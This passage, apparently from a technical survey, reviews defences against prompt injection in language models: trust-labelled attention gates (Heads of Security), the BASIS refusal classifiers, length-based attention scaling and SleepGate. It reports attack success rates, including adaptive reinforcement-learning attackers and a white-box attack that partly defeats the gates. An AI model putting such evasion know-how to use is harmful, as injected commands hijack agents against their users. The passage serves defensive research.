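A defence inside the attention heads can act directly on the competition between a user's request and an injected command. In Heads of Security, the defence by Shilov and colleagues, software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. Each head then has a learned gate for each kind of text, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the attention it receives:

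$$a_j = \frac{\gamma_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_i \gamma_i\, e^{s_i}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the usual attention score and $\gamma_j$ is the gate for that token's kind of text. Suppose the request and the injected command have equal scores, so without gating each gets half of their combined attention. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request's share rises to 0.91.

The rest of the model stays fixed. Training sets only 46,080 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, a leading defence that fine-tunes the model. Shilov and colleagues trained both kinds of defence on similar data, but their effects on few-shot prompts were very different:

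| Accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K), no examples | 93.0% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Maths problems, 1 example | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| Maths problems, 8 examples | 95.7% | 68.0% | 95.7% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro), no examples | 67.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% |
| Exam questions, 5 examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

With SecAlign, the model often answered one of the example questions instead of the final one. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on single-turn prompts taught it a shortcut that fails in other formats, and that more varied training data might prevent this. The maths results are better evidence about learning from examples, because examples helped there. Eight examples raised the undefended model's score by 2.7 points and the gated model's by 2.8. On the exam questions, examples lowered even the undefended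 model's score, so that test shows only that the gates added little confusion.

These tests labelled the whole prompt as trusted, so they don't show whether a model can still learn from examples in an untrusted document. The gates would also do little against a many-shot jailbreak that a user types directly, unless the software labels it as untrusted. Like masking intrusion heads, the method depends on a marked boundary between trusted and untrusted text.

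The gates can also make a model worse at tasks that use tools. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attack success against Llama-3.3-70B fell from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. On the AgentDyn benchmark, attack success fell from 18.5% to 1.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed when there was no attack also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%. Some tasks require a model to follow instructions in outside material, such as steps for installing software, and a strict boundary interferes with this. The full set of gates also reduced how often GPT-OSS-20B reported an injection in an email, from 11% to 3%.

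To test attackers who adapt, Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to attack particular targets. The best attacker succeeded 97% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against Heads of Security. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The low rates against Heads of Security may understate the risk, because the attacker trained directly against its gates in GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts and so had little success to learn from. Another attack, which used full access to the model's internals, still reached a 50% success rate against the gated GPT-OSS-20B, but needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended version.

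### Refusing only when an injection would work

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves attention unchanged and uses it to decide when to refuse. For each head, it calculates the same ratio of attention to instruction and data as Attention Tracker's code does. One simple classifier uses these ratios to estimate whether an injection is present, and another estimates whether the model will obey it. BASIS refuses only when both estimates are high.

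The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, which had to classify texts as positive or negative. They wrote six versions of the developer's instruction and ran 500 attacks on each. Depending on the instruction, the model ignored between 235 and all 500 attacks. Detectors that refuse whenever they find an injection rejected 86% to 100% of the attacks the model would have ignored, while BASIS rejected 0% to 12%.

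At most 3.8% of all attacks both got past BASIS and succeeded. That figure is low partly because the total includes attacks that would have failed even without BASIS. With one version of the instruction, the model followed 43 of the 500 attacks. BASIS missed nine of them, which is 21% of the attacks the model followed but only 1.8% of all 500.

Qin and colleagues also tested attackers who could see the classifiers' scores, and they report strong protection across eight types of attack. Long documents may be harder for the classifiers, as they were for Attention Tracker. BASIS doesn't alter the model, so it can affect learning from examples only by refusing a harmless prompt.

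### Scaling attention with length

Harmless text can still dilute attention to the evidence even when no one is attacking the model. One remedy is to multiply all attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. With $n$ filler tokens that each score $g$ below the evidence, and a factor of $c \ln n$, the evidence's share becomes

$$a_* = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-cg\ln n}} = \frac{1}{1+n^{1-cg}}.$$

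The evidence's share of attention stops falling with context length once $cg$ reaches 1. Suppose the evidence's attention score is 8 higher than each filler token's. Without scaling, its share drops from 0.75 with 1,000 filler tokens to 0.09 with 32,000. If the scaling factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens and grows with the logarithm of the length, it reaches 1.5 at 32,000, and the evidence's share is 0.84.

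Scaling attention scores enlarges every difference between them, so it helps only if the right text already has the highest score. A rival or injected command that scores 0.5 higher than the right text normally gets 1.6 times as much attention, and scaling by a factor of 1.5 raises this to 2.1 times. The failed test by Gao and colleagues suggests that a model may also have to be trained with the scaling in place.

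The equations suggest that scaling could either help or harm learning from examples. It would keep a long document from drawing attention away from a few useful examples. But a head that concentrates on the one or two closest examples also loses the benefit of averaging over many, which could weaken both useful sets of examples and many-shot attacks.

### Suppressing outdated values

Scaling can't determine which of several values for the same item is current. *Learning to Forget* proposes SleepGate, which marks an entry in the context as outdated when a later one appears to concern the same item. A small network then gives each entry a retention score $r$ between 0 and 1, and SleepGate adds $5\ln r$ to the entry's attention score. If $r$ is 0.01, this cuts the entry's weight by a factor of ten billion.

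Xie trained a tiny transformer, with 793,000 parameters, to report the latest of several values for one item. With SleepGate, it was right 97% to 99.5% of the time when there were 2, 5 or 10 values, but only 16.5% of the time when there were 30. Five alternatives, including an ordinary transformer, never did better than 18%. This comparison is weak evidence about interference because the ordinary transformer had not learned the basic task, and was right only 8% of the time even when there was one value.

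Xie gives two explanations for the failure with 30 values. The more plausible one is that the network could not distinguish so many similar entries and failed to mark some old values as outdated. Xie also suggests that the attention left on the 29 old values may add up and overwhelm the current one, but if each kept only a ten-billionth of its normal weight, the total would be far too small for that.

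That explanation also suggests that SleepGate could harm in-context learning. The examples in a few-shot prompt often share a format and sometimes a label, so SleepGate could mistake earlier examples for outdated versions of later ones. Xie's experiment used only streams of updates in which each new value replaced the last, so it did not test whether SleepGate would keep useful examples.
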